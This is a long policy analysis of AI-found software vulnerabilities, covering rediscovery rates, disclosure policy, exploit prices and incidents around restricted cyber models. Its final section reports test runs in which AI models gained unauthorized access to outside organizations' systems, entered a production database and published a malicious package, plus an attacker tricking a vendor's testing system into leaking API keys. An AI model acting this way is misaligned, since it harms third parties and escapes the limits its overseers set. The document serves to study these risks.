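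RAND's sample came from skilled people looking for flaws they could use for years, so they had reason to avoid searching where everyone else was. The other sample came from popular open-source projects, where many people use the same public tools to look for bounties, and some of those flaws would never have led to a working exploit. Each sample may fairly represent its own kind of flaw, so a government estimating the risk of keeping a flaw should ask which kind it has.

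Both methods also undercount rediscoveries. If a Russian agency had found the same flaw as RAND's private group, it would have kept the flaw secret, and RAND would have recorded no rediscovery. In the public data, if a vendor repairs a flaw after six weeks, anyone else has only those six weeks to report it.

The gap between the two studies may be smaller than the gap between their headline figures. RAND also found that a quarter of its flaws became public within about a year and a half. At a steady pace, that would be roughly 17 percent in the first year, which is within the other study's range. RAND calculated the 5.7 percent figure differently, as the median over many years for a hypothetical holder who removes published flaws from its stock once a year. That figure is reasonable for a stockpile but risky to apply to a newly found flaw.

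The rate at which others find the same flaws greatly affects how much defenders gain from repairing them. Suppose Glasswing members repair 1,000 old flaws. If others would have found 5.7 percent of the remaining flaws each year, they would have found about 250 within five years. At 20 percent a year, they would have found about 670. Attackers would have used fewer than that in both cases, because many of the other finders are honest and attackers use only a small share of known flaws, whether people or AI tools found them.

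### Whether flaws are dense or sparse

Security researchers have long argued over whether software contains few serious flaws or an almost endless supply. If an image library has ten, each repair removes a tenth of what an attacker could use. If there are 6,000, a figure from an example in HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, one repair makes no visible difference. Sparse flaws favor disclosure, because an agency and its adversaries are likely to find the same ones and the vendor can hope to fix them all. If flaws are dense, others are unlikely to know about the one an agency keeps, and attackers can replace a flaw that gets repaired.

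HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, argues that people believed flaws were sparse mainly because they found them slowly. Its example is Firefox, which had already had decades of security review. In early 2026 the public model Claude Opus 4.6 scanned about 6,000 files in two weeks and filed 112 reports, from which Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then found 271 more bugs, so the earlier scan had left many flaws unfound.

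Overlap between searchers gives a rough way to estimate the total. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by marking the fish they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 10 are the same:

estimated number of flaws = 50 × 40 / 10 = 200

If the teams had found only one flaw in common, the estimate would have been 2,000. But the method assumes that the two teams search independently. Suppose the library has 2,000 flaws, and both teams use the same AI model, which can detect only 100 of them. The teams can then expect to find 20 flaws in common, and the formula gives an estimate of 100. They would conclude that they had nearly finished, even though 1,900 flaws that the model can't detect would remain.

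Software can therefore contain many flaws even if any one model can find only a few of them. After defenders repair nearly all of those few, a stronger model will still find others that were already there.

### When many people run similar models

Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, noticed the change early in 2026. Willison (2026) quotes one of them, Willy Tarreau, as saying that the kernel's private security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most of the reports were correct. The list also received duplicate reports every day, with two different people reporting the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

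By May, the Linux project's documentation stated that several researchers find the same AI-detected bugs at once, "often on the same day", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Torvalds, who leads Linux development, said such bugs were almost by definition not secret. Under the resulting rule, described in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, people who find a flaw with AI should treat it as public and send it straight to the maintainers responsible, with a tested way to reproduce it, instead of using the private security list.

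Lang (2026), an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, also reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, concludes that embargoes matter much less now because attackers can ask their own model. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, had taught new team members to treat outside reports as a favor.

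These accounts are good evidence that rediscovery has risen in heavily searched open-source code. They do not give a yearly rate, and they include only people who chose to report a flaw. The number of attackers who found the same bug and kept it secret is unknown. A printer's closed-source software, which few people examine, may still have flaws that nobody else finds for years.

Two controlled tests from 2026 measured whether a second model can find a flaw that an AI system has already found, and their results differ widely. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) collected 95 published flaws, in eight open-source projects, that the security startup AISLE credits its own AI system with finding. It gave ten small or cheap models the code from before the repairs and pointed each one to the files containing the flaw. A finding counted only if it identified the same mistake, how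 an attacker could reach it and the harm that would follow.

The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four scans, and all ten models together found 85 across all runs. Twelve scans split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, so an attacker with a small budget could do well by mixing models. On average, a single scan found only about two thirds of the flaws that the same model found in four, so a defender who scans once leaves flaws that an attacker may find by running the same model again.

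In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, models did much worse on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, finding the intended flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts even though they again had the right files. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of those six successes, finding one flaw in all three attempts, another in two, and the other four in none. The comparison with other models is less useful than it looks because the paper reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 but lists a model identifier that belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Its version of Kimi K2 is about as old.

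Much of the difference between the tests probably comes from the flaws they used. All six Mythos-linked flaws were in low-level systems code written in C, and in HoF-Bench the typical model found only 31 percent of the flaws in C, compared with 81 percent in JavaScript. Models in the Mythos test also had tight limits on time and tools. AISLE sells AI security scanning, so its researchers have an interest in showing that cheap models are good enough, but they published the dataset so that others can repeat the test. Neither test required models to search whole projects for the flaw.

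Because models in both tests find some flaws nearly every time and others almost never, a flaw that one scan has found is more likely than a randomly chosen flaw to be found by another. For example, half the flaws in a program might be easy, with a 50 percent chance that any one scan finds each of them, and half might be hard, with a 2 percent chance. A scan would then find a randomly chosen flaw 26 percent of the time. But a flaw that the defender has just found is almost certainly easy, so an attacker's single scan has a 48 percent chance of finding it too. If ten other people each scan the program once, the chance that at least one finds it is 97 percent.

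When an agency's own AI model finds a flaw, the old rediscovery rates of 6 or 20 percent a year are a poor guide to how likely outsiders with a similar model are to find it too. This overlap makes a head start more valuable to defenders with privileged access. It also makes a flaw that is waiting for a volunteer to fix it much more dangerous than it would have been in 2017.

### China's two-day rule

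China's 2021 reporting rule, which led Microsoft to cut back its early warnings, requires makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. It also limits what researchers may publish before a patch exists and bars them from giving unpublished flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

The VEP deals mainly with flaws that the US government itself finds. Under China's rule, the state learns of flaws that others have found, usually before a patch exists. If a foreign researcher reports the caption bug to a Chinese printer maker under a 90-day deadline, the ministry could know about it 88 days before the public does.

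The ministry can use this knowledge to warn users, and the rule requires vendors to repair their products promptly. But according to a 2023 report by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the vulnerability reports that the ministry receives also reach an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese groups' greater use of zero-days likely reflected the first full year of the new rule. The company inferred this from the timing, since nobody outside has matched a reported flaw to a later attack.

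The Chinese government expects companies to tell it about vulnerabilities they find. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool, and reported it to the tool's volunteer maintainers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

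This creates a problem for developers that report flaws found by their AI models. If Anthropic found a flaw in a router made by Tenda, telling the company would probably put the flaw in the ministry's hands within days. If Anthropic kept quiet, Tenda's customers, many of them outside China, would be left with a flaw that nobody is fixing. The more likely Chinese researchers are to find the flaw with their own models, the less risk reporting it adds.

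The United States has no general duty of this kind. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse set up under a 2026 executive order to help government and industry handle flaws found by AI. Companies can choose whether to join. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, objects that the order gives the government 30 days' advance notice from AI labs but does not specify how flaws found by the labs' models should reach defenders.

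### The VEP's questions applied to a model

A developer deciding who gets a cyber model could ask most of the questions in the VEP charter. The answers would look quite different.

| The charter asks | For the caption bug | For a model like Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| How widely do people use the product? | Every system with the image library | Almost all software |
| How likely are others to get it? | Depends on who else searches the library | Likely within months, through rivals or open-weight models |
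| Will a fix exist, and will users install it? | One maintainer and known downstream makers | Thousands of vendors and volunteers with long queues |
| What is secrecy worth to the holder? | Access to some foreign systems | Revenue, influence and a lead over rivals |
| What happens to relations with others? | Anger if a vendor learns it was left exposed | Anger from companies and allies without access |

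The charter's intermediate options are an even closer parallel to privileged access. An agency can tell a few organizations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, much as a developer can give defenders a model's findings without access to the model.

Disclosing a vulnerability and releasing a model have opposite effects. When an agency discloses the caption bug and users install the patch, the agency and its enemies both lose the ability to exploit it, whereas releasing a model gives everyone a new ability. The charter's preference for disclosure therefore supports reporting the flaws that a model finds, but doesn't directly support releasing the model itself. For the same reason, the government's secrecy about vulnerabilities under the VEP is not comparable to restricting access to a model.

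The timescales also differ. An agency can keep a flaw secret for years and then end the danger by warning one vendor, as the NSA tried to do with EternalBlue. A developer's restriction on a model is useful only while attackers lack a comparable one. Estimates so far put that period at months, so a yearly review would often come after attackers had caught up.

Developers could still copy parts of the process. They could write down in advance the questions they use to decide whether to restrict a model, and set a date when the restriction ends unless they renew it. They could also publish numbers that the VEP's public count lacks, including how many flaws admitted defenders found, how many they held back and how many have been patched. Anthropic's dashboard already shows much of this for the open-source projects it scans itself, which is more than the US government publishes about the flaws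 it knows of.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

By December 2026, disclosure decisions involved flaws in the mathematics behind encryption as well as flaws in programs. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

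The NSA had already called for a faster move to those standards on December 2. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the government had also asked the labs to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results. The labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei says it was unclear whether all of them had paused. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that they had, citing two unnamed people. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

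Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements. The right to see findings first would resemble China's two-day rule, though for a much narrower set of discoveries. It would also give the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes, an early view of weaknesses it might want to use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

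Governments have kept mathematical discoveries secret before, for a while. IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, in 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academic researchers rediscovered it about 16 years later. In 2026, two companies found weaknesses within months of each other. The joint statement does not confirm that they found the same weaknesses, but the short gap makes another 16 years of secrecy hard to imagine. A Reuters source cited some estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by 90 days, and the two months that Anthropic reportedly lost are a large part of that lead.

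How much a pause harms defenders depends on what they would do with further results. A maintainer has to know where the bug is to repair the image library, but a bank that uses a weak encryption method needs to know only that it should switch to the replacement, which already exists. The December warning gave no method of attack, yet it led Google and Mozilla to speed up their moves to newer encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. Keeping the details secret therefore harms defenders less here than it would with ordinary software. It also protects more, because the replacement takes years to reach everyone and an attacker who recorded encrypted messages earlier may be able to read them later, even if their owners install the replacement now.

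The same reasoning does not apply to research on the post-quantum standards that will replace the old ones. If the new standards have a weakness, banks and governments need to know before they finish switching. The joint statement makes a similar point when it says that trust in a system comes from its surviving repeated attempts to break it. A pause that let the labs keep testing the new standards, while holding back on methods for breaking the old ones, would preserve most of the secrecy and give more warning of flaws than a full pause would.

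## What exploit prices can show

Governments that don't find the flaws they need can buy exploits instead. If privileged access helps defenders remove flaws that attackers rely on, working exploits should become scarcer, and buyers may have to pay more. But exploit prices also change for other reasons, and very few sales become public.

### What each kind of buyer pays for

Software makers pay bounties for flaws in their products so they can fix them. Most bounties are far below the sums in headlines. In October 2025 Apple said it had awarded over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. Its top award at the time, $1 million, required a zero-click exploit chain, which is a series of exploits that together take over a device without the victim doing anything.

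Exploit brokers such as Zerodium, Crowdfense and the Russian firm Operation Zero pay for secrecy, so the seller must not tell the software's maker about the flaw. Some governments also buy directly from the firms that write exploits. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) traces the FBI's San Bernardino purchase to Azimuth, which received $900,000, according to the Washington Post.

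Criminals mostly want to make money from many victims before those victims install a patch. One forum seller asked $30,000 for an exploit against FortiOS, the software on a common brand of firewall. Criminals can also attack old flaws on unpatched machines or buy stolen passwords, which limits what they will pay for a zero-day.

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates four things whose price people often call the price of a bug: the flaw itself, a working step in an attack, a complete chain, and access to the victim's data.

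| Buyer | What it gets | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A report of a memory error in Chrome | From $500 | Offer |
| Apple | A complete chain, so that it can fix the flaws | Up to $2 million before bonuses | Offer |
| Crowdfense | A complete chain that stays secret | Up to $9 million | Offer |
| FBI | One unlocked iPhone | $900,000 | Payment reported by the press |
| Chinese government customers | One hacked email account | $10,000 to $75,000 | Prices in a US indictment |
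| Criminals | An exploit for a firewall | $30,000 | Asking price |

Apple's $2 million and Crowdfense's $9 million are prices for different things. A researcher who sells to Apple can usually publish the work later and faces little legal risk. A researcher who sells to a broker like Crowdfense gives up both advantages and may have to keep the exploit working after the sale.

### Offers for a complete phone takeover

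The longest public series of prices is for attacks that take over a phone remotely. Fortune (2016) and *After Apple offers $200,000 for iPhone hacks, a private firm offers $500,000* cover the early offers. The main sources for the later broker offers are SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks* and *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, and Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits*.

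| Date | Buyer | Top offer for iPhone | Top offer for Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million | |
| August 2016 | Zerodium and Exodus | $500,000 | |
| August 2016 | Apple | $200,000 | |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million, up from $1.5 million | |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
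| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |
| November 2025 | Apple | $2 million, up from $1 million | |
| Spring 2026 | Google | | $1.5 million, up from $1 million |

The safest comparisons are between offers from the same buyer. Crowdfense more than doubled its offer for iPhone exploits in five years, and Apple's top award rose tenfold in nine years. Even these comparisons are rough, because phones became harder to attack and buyers changed their conditions. For example, Apple now pays its top award only for attacks on its latest hardware and software.

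The broker prices also stop two years before Project Glasswing, and no dated broker list from after April 2026 appears to be public. An undated ForkLog article lists Crowdfense's offers at $7 million for iPhone and $5 million for Android, the same as in 2024. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that AI has not made finding flaws a cheap commodity, because brokers still offer up to $9 million for a chain. But that figure is also from Crowdfense's 2024 list, which predates the models that might have changed the price. Vlcek also writes for AISLE, which has a product to sell.

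### What one seller was promised

The best recent evidence of contract prices comes from a criminal case. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a company that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight tools or components and sold them to Operation Zero. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives three contract prices from court records: about $240,000 in 2022, $2 million in December 2023 and $500,000 in June 2025.

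Operation Zero signed the $2 million contract less than three months after offering up to $20 million for phone exploits. The court document describes the price as consistent with an offer the broker had advertised that September, so the broker could pay a tenth of its advertised maximum and still honor its offer. The tool may also have been only part of an exploit chain, since the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes the stolen goods as exploit components.

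Under the 2025 contract, Williams was to get $300,000 first and then two payments of $100,000 each, the last due in September. His contracts generally made later payments depend on the code still working. If the 2025 contract did too, a patch in the first few weeks could have cost him up to $200,000 of the $500,000 price. Sellers can therefore earn less when exploits stop working sooner, even if brokers don't change their listed prices.

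The value of the tools depended heavily on who was estimating it. The contracts promised Williams a little over $4 million in total. He told the FBI that the loss of just two of the tools had cost his employer about $35 million, and a judge ordered him to pay Trenchant and its parent company $10 million, according to Zero Day. A thief can accept a low price because he did not pay for the research. The broker can also resell what it buys, and Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. None of these figures measures what Trenchant spent to develop the exploits, which is the cost defenders would like to raise.

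Academic studies mostly cover crime forums and bug bounties, where researchers can collect records. Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) used data from a Russian crime forum and found that exploits there cost about as much as vendors paid in bounties, or more. It also found that attackers more often used the exploits that forum members traded most actively. Sridhar and Ng's *Hacking for Good* (2021) studied bounties on HackerOne and estimated that a 10 percent higher bounty brings in only 1 to 2 percent more valid reports, which suggests that money is not the main motive for many bug hunters.

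Government purchases are much harder to study. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential to the trade in hacking tools, and their secrecy as a gap in current policy.

### Why the same price can mean different things

Better defenses raise the price of an exploit by making it harder to build. Apple gave this as a reason for doubling its top bug bounty award after it added a protection called Memory Integrity Enforcement to its newest iPhones. It wanted researchers to keep attacking the phones despite the extra work.

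Prices also rise when more buyers compete. *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* reports that Operation Zero attributed its 2023 offer to high demand. Politics can also raise prices. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the United States sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026. If fewer people now dare to sell to the company, it may have to offer more, even though phones are no harder to break into.

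Exploit prices fall when supply rises sharply. In May 2020 Zerodium announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploits for two to three months because it had received so many. AI could also lower prices by making exploits cheaper to produce. In May 2026 three people at the security firm Calif used Mythos Preview to get around Apple's new memory protection on a Mac in five days, according to the Chinese-language report *AI批量轰炸苹果bug赏金计划，审核团队已下线* (程, 2026). Apple had spent five years developing that protection. The attack worked only for someone who could already run a program on the Mac, so it was much less powerful than a zero-click phone takeover, but a result like this once took skilled teams much longer.

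When exploits stop working sooner, their prices can rise or fall. Each exploit is worth less to a buyer. But an agency that wants constant access has to replace its exploits more often, and if sellers can't keep up, the extra demand raises prices.

A lawsuit from July 2026 illustrates how much sellers depend on secrecy. Magnet Forensics, which makes phone-hacking tools for police, accused a former contractor of giving details of a flaw in older iPhone chips to a Spanish company, which then published them. Magnet says the publication drew Apple's attention to the flaw and sharply reduced the value of its tool to existing customers (Antipov 2026, *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть*, in Russian).

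Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the offensive security firm Margin Research, thinks AI has made it a routine risk that someone else will find the flaw an exploit relies on. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) uses "half-day" for an exploit of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, in software that AI models search heavily. The exploit works as well as any other zero-day for a short time, but the buyer has to assume that someone else will soon find the flaw. D'Antoine expects buyers to need exploits faster and in larger numbers. Her account supports the idea that exploits are lasting less time in widely searched products, though she gives no prices and her firm does business in this market.

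### Bounties since AI reports took off

Bounty programs have changed a great deal in 2026, though often for reasons that have little to do with attackers' costs.

| When in 2026 | Program | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January | curl | Ended payments |
| Spring | Internet Bug Bounty, for open-source projects | Stopped accepting new reports |
| April | Nextcloud | Paused its program |
| Spring | Google Chrome | Cut the base reward for memory errors to $500 |
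| Spring | Google Android | Raised its top award to $1.5 million |
| July | GitHub | Cut public rewards and added an invitation-only program |
| August | Apple | Limited the number of open reports |
| October | Google's open-source bounty | Suspended most new reports until 2027 |

curl ended its bounty more than two months before Project Glasswing began, so the program can't have caused that decision. Its maintainers had received 20 reports in the first three weeks of the year, and none described a real vulnerability. They first moved reporting to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne's platform in February, as daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) explains, without bringing back the payments. AI was not useless to them. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

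Other programs also struggled to review what they received. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were wrong or of poor quality (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). When Google suspended its open-source bounty, it said that the vast majority of the automated reports were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and needs four hours to check each report, and one report in 20 is real, the company spends $8,000 on reviewing for each real flaw, which may be more than the bounty. A program can therefore become too expensive to run even if flaws are no cheaper to find.

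Apple limited bug-bounty reports, though d'Antoine calls the change a pause. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, notes the concern that the limit could delay credible reports. Even before the limit, two Calif researchers had driven to Apple's headquarters to hand-deliver their 55-page report so that it would not get lost among the others.

Google's changes to its Chrome and Android bounties are better price evidence. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of what they were, while a full Chrome exploit chain still earns up to $250,000. Google's own tools can now explain many bugs and suggest fixes, so it no longer needs long reports from outsiders. On Android, it wants flaws that AI tools have trouble finding. These changes suggest that single, ordinary flaws have become cheap and that complete chains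 are still hard to build.

Attackers probably benefit from cheaper flaws too. But Google made these changes when public models were already driving up the number of reports, so the new rewards don't isolate the effect of giving Mythos Preview to a few companies. Although Google now pays less for each bug, it paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026.

Some of the money may move from finding flaws to fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty had spent 80 percent of its payouts on discoveries and 20 percent on repairs, and that HackerOne paused it because AI had upset the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them. The pause ended funding for the bounty program of Node.js, a widely used tool for running web software, according to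 Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Google now points researchers to a program that pays for patches. If Sridhar and Ng's estimate still holds, lower bounties will discourage fewer honest finders than the size of the cuts suggests, but their data predate the surge in AI reports.

### A cheaper exploit can still cost defenders

A worked example shows how the price of an exploit can fall while attackers gain. The dollar figures are invented, but the exploit's starting lifespan of 6.9 years is RAND's average.

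Suppose an intelligence agency wants to have a working phone exploit at all times, and each month of use is worth $20,000 to it. An exploit costs $690,000 to develop. Leaving out interest and the cost of switching to a new exploit:

yearly cost of access = cost of one exploit / years it lasts

| Case | Exploit life | Cost to develop | Worth to the agency | Yearly cost of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
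| Starting point | 6.9 years | $690,000 | $1,656,000 | $100,000 |
| Shorter life only | 1 year | $690,000 | $240,000 | $690,000 |
| Cheaper development only | 6.9 years | $69,000 | $1,656,000 | $10,000 |
| Both changes | 1 year | $69,000 | $240,000 | $69,000 |

When an exploit's life falls to one year, it is worth about 86 percent less to the agency. If development also becomes ten times cheaper, the yearly cost of access falls 31 percent, from $100,000 to $69,000. The price of an exploit must also fall, by at least 65 percent, because sellers initially needed at least $690,000 to avoid a loss and the agency would now pay at most $240,000. Someone who saw only the drop in price could not tell that spying had become cheaper.

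Defenders hope for the second case, in which exploits fail sooner but cost as much to develop as before. An exploit then costs $690,000 but is worth only $240,000, so the agency stops buying. If AI makes development ten times cheaper, defenders have to cut exploit life to about eight months to raise the yearly cost of access back to $100,000.

The cost of switching exploits can reverse the result. The agency has to test each new exploit, adapt its other tools and perhaps break into the same phones again, which gives the targets another chance to notice. If this costs more than about $36,000 each time, the agency's yearly cost rises after both changes. At $50,000 per switch, it rises from about $107,000 to $119,000. Defenders who detect intrusions well could therefore raise attackers' costs even if exploits become much cheaper.

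### Evidence that would settle it

A useful measure would divide what buyers paid by the number of months the exploit worked. It would also count volume in months of access, because a buyer who needs seven short-lived exploits instead of one long-lived one hasn't gained anything.

| Price of a month's access | Months of access sold | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Fall | Exploits are harder to supply, so attackers' costs have risen |
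| Rises | Rise | More buyers want exploits |
| Falls | Rise | Exploits are cheaper to supply |
| Falls | Fall | Buyers want fewer exploits, perhaps because stolen passwords are easier |

The first row shows the pattern that defender access should produce. Researchers could credit privileged access in particular only if exploit lifespans also fell more in the products of companies with access than in similar products from companies without it. This difference should appear soon after access begins and narrow once comparable models become public. Total break-ins also matter, because attackers who give up on phone exploits may target passwords or a small printer maker's software instead.

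Phone exploit prices are a poor test of Project Glasswing because Apple and Google both joined at the start, so neither can serve as an outside comparison. Crowdfense's 2024 list also included WhatsApp exploits at up to $5 million, and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, was not a launch partner. If the iPhone price rose much more than the WhatsApp price in a new list, that would be some evidence for the program, but not strong evidence, because an attack that begins in WhatsApp may still need flaws in the phone's operating system.

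So far, the evidence does not match the first row. D'Antoine's account suggests exploits are lasting less time, but she also thinks the supply of short-lived exploits is growing. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws also rose slightly, though it covers attacks, not sales. The only price data since April are bounties.

Court cases will probably provide more contract prices, but slowly. Williams signed his first contract in 2022, and his case did not become public until 2025. Governments that buy exploits know what they pay and how long each exploit works. They could publish a yearly index of the cost per month of access, without naming products or sellers. Outsiders could then see whether attackers' costs are rising without waiting years for the next trial.

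## Leaks, misuse and attacks on record

Incident reports are more direct evidence than exploit prices. They can show whether outsiders have obtained restricted models, and what attackers without access use instead. One leak apparently happened on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

### Outsiders on launch day

On April 7, 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum started using Claude Mythos Preview, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models, and one worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used this person's credentials and information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training company. They guessed where to find the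 model based on what they knew of Anthropic's habits.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment | Anthropic's statement |
| Anthropic had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems | Anthropic's statement |
| The group could use the model | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
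| The group got in on April 7 and used the model regularly | One unnamed person, and documents Bloomberg viewed |
| The group did not use it for cyberattacks | The unnamed person |

The access lasted at least two weeks. The group still had it when Bloomberg published its story on April 21, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The reports from that week give no end date for the access or results from Anthropic's investigation.

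The group reportedly gave the model harmless tasks out of curiosity. Anthropic could check this against its logs, but outsiders can rely only on the source's account. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) points out that good intentions are a poor safeguard for a model that can write working exploits by itself.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the admitted companies probably had access. Lindner also concluded that if a random forum had the model, China must already have it too. That is possible, since a state has far more resources than a group of hobbyists, but Lindner offered no evidence.

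### Would the later rules have stopped it?

Most of the login rules that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced later in 2026, such as OpenAI's hardware keys, protect against outsiders who steal a password or key. Yubico, which sells hardware keys, reports in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that OpenAI was also tightening access for high-risk organizations and countries. Anthropic now requires administrators in its two higher tiers to turn off API keys altogether.

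These rules would have done less against the April group, because one member was an insider. A contractor's employee can pass an identity check, log in with a hardware key and then let friends type the requests. Rules that limit access to named people would have helped more. Under Anthropic's current program, an administrator has to add each user to an approved workspace, so knowing where the model is would not be enough to use it.

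But that program's rules cover organizations that apply for access, whereas the contractor in April was working for Anthropic. A developer also has to control which employees of its suppliers, including the companies that test its models, can access a restricted model.

### Stolen keys and a search for an unreleased model

At least one criminal has deliberately targeted AI vendors. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian-speaking extortionist, previously known for attacking hotel-booking and financial companies, who tricked one vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's API keys and used them for further attacks. Over about four days, the attacker tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies. The attacker's stated goal was to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than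 a dozen approaches failed.

Attackers who only wanted access to public models had more success with stolen keys. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group, used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic's rule that approved users replace their keys every seven days would have limited that to a week at most, unless the thieves could also steal the replacements.

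A stolen key provides computing power at somebody else's expense and makes the attack look like the owner's work.

### No public case of misuse by an admitted user

There appears to be no public case of a vetted user, or someone who stole a vetted user's account, using a restricted cyber model to attack anyone. In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models through August.

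That is some evidence that vetting and safeguards work, but it comes from Anthropic's own monitoring. Fable had been public for only about three months. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases for the report, which might not include a careful tester who sold one exploit.

A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted. An applicant might cite a record of paid bug reports to support a request for access. If the affiliate's claim is true, such a record shows skill but doesn't show that the applicant is honest.

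Restricted models have also reached real systems without anyone misusing them. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* lists Mythos 5 among the models involved and says all six runs took place at Irregular, an outside testing company. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that one model got into a production database and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

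OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to try their AI tools on real attack material before they need them, to avoid refusals like those Hugging Face met. A developer can cause incidents like these without releasing a model to anyone, because it still has to test the model.

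### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival copy part of a model's ability by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic's September report attributes unauthorized campaigns of this kind to seven Chinese labs. The largest, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Every campaign targeted models on general release, and Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

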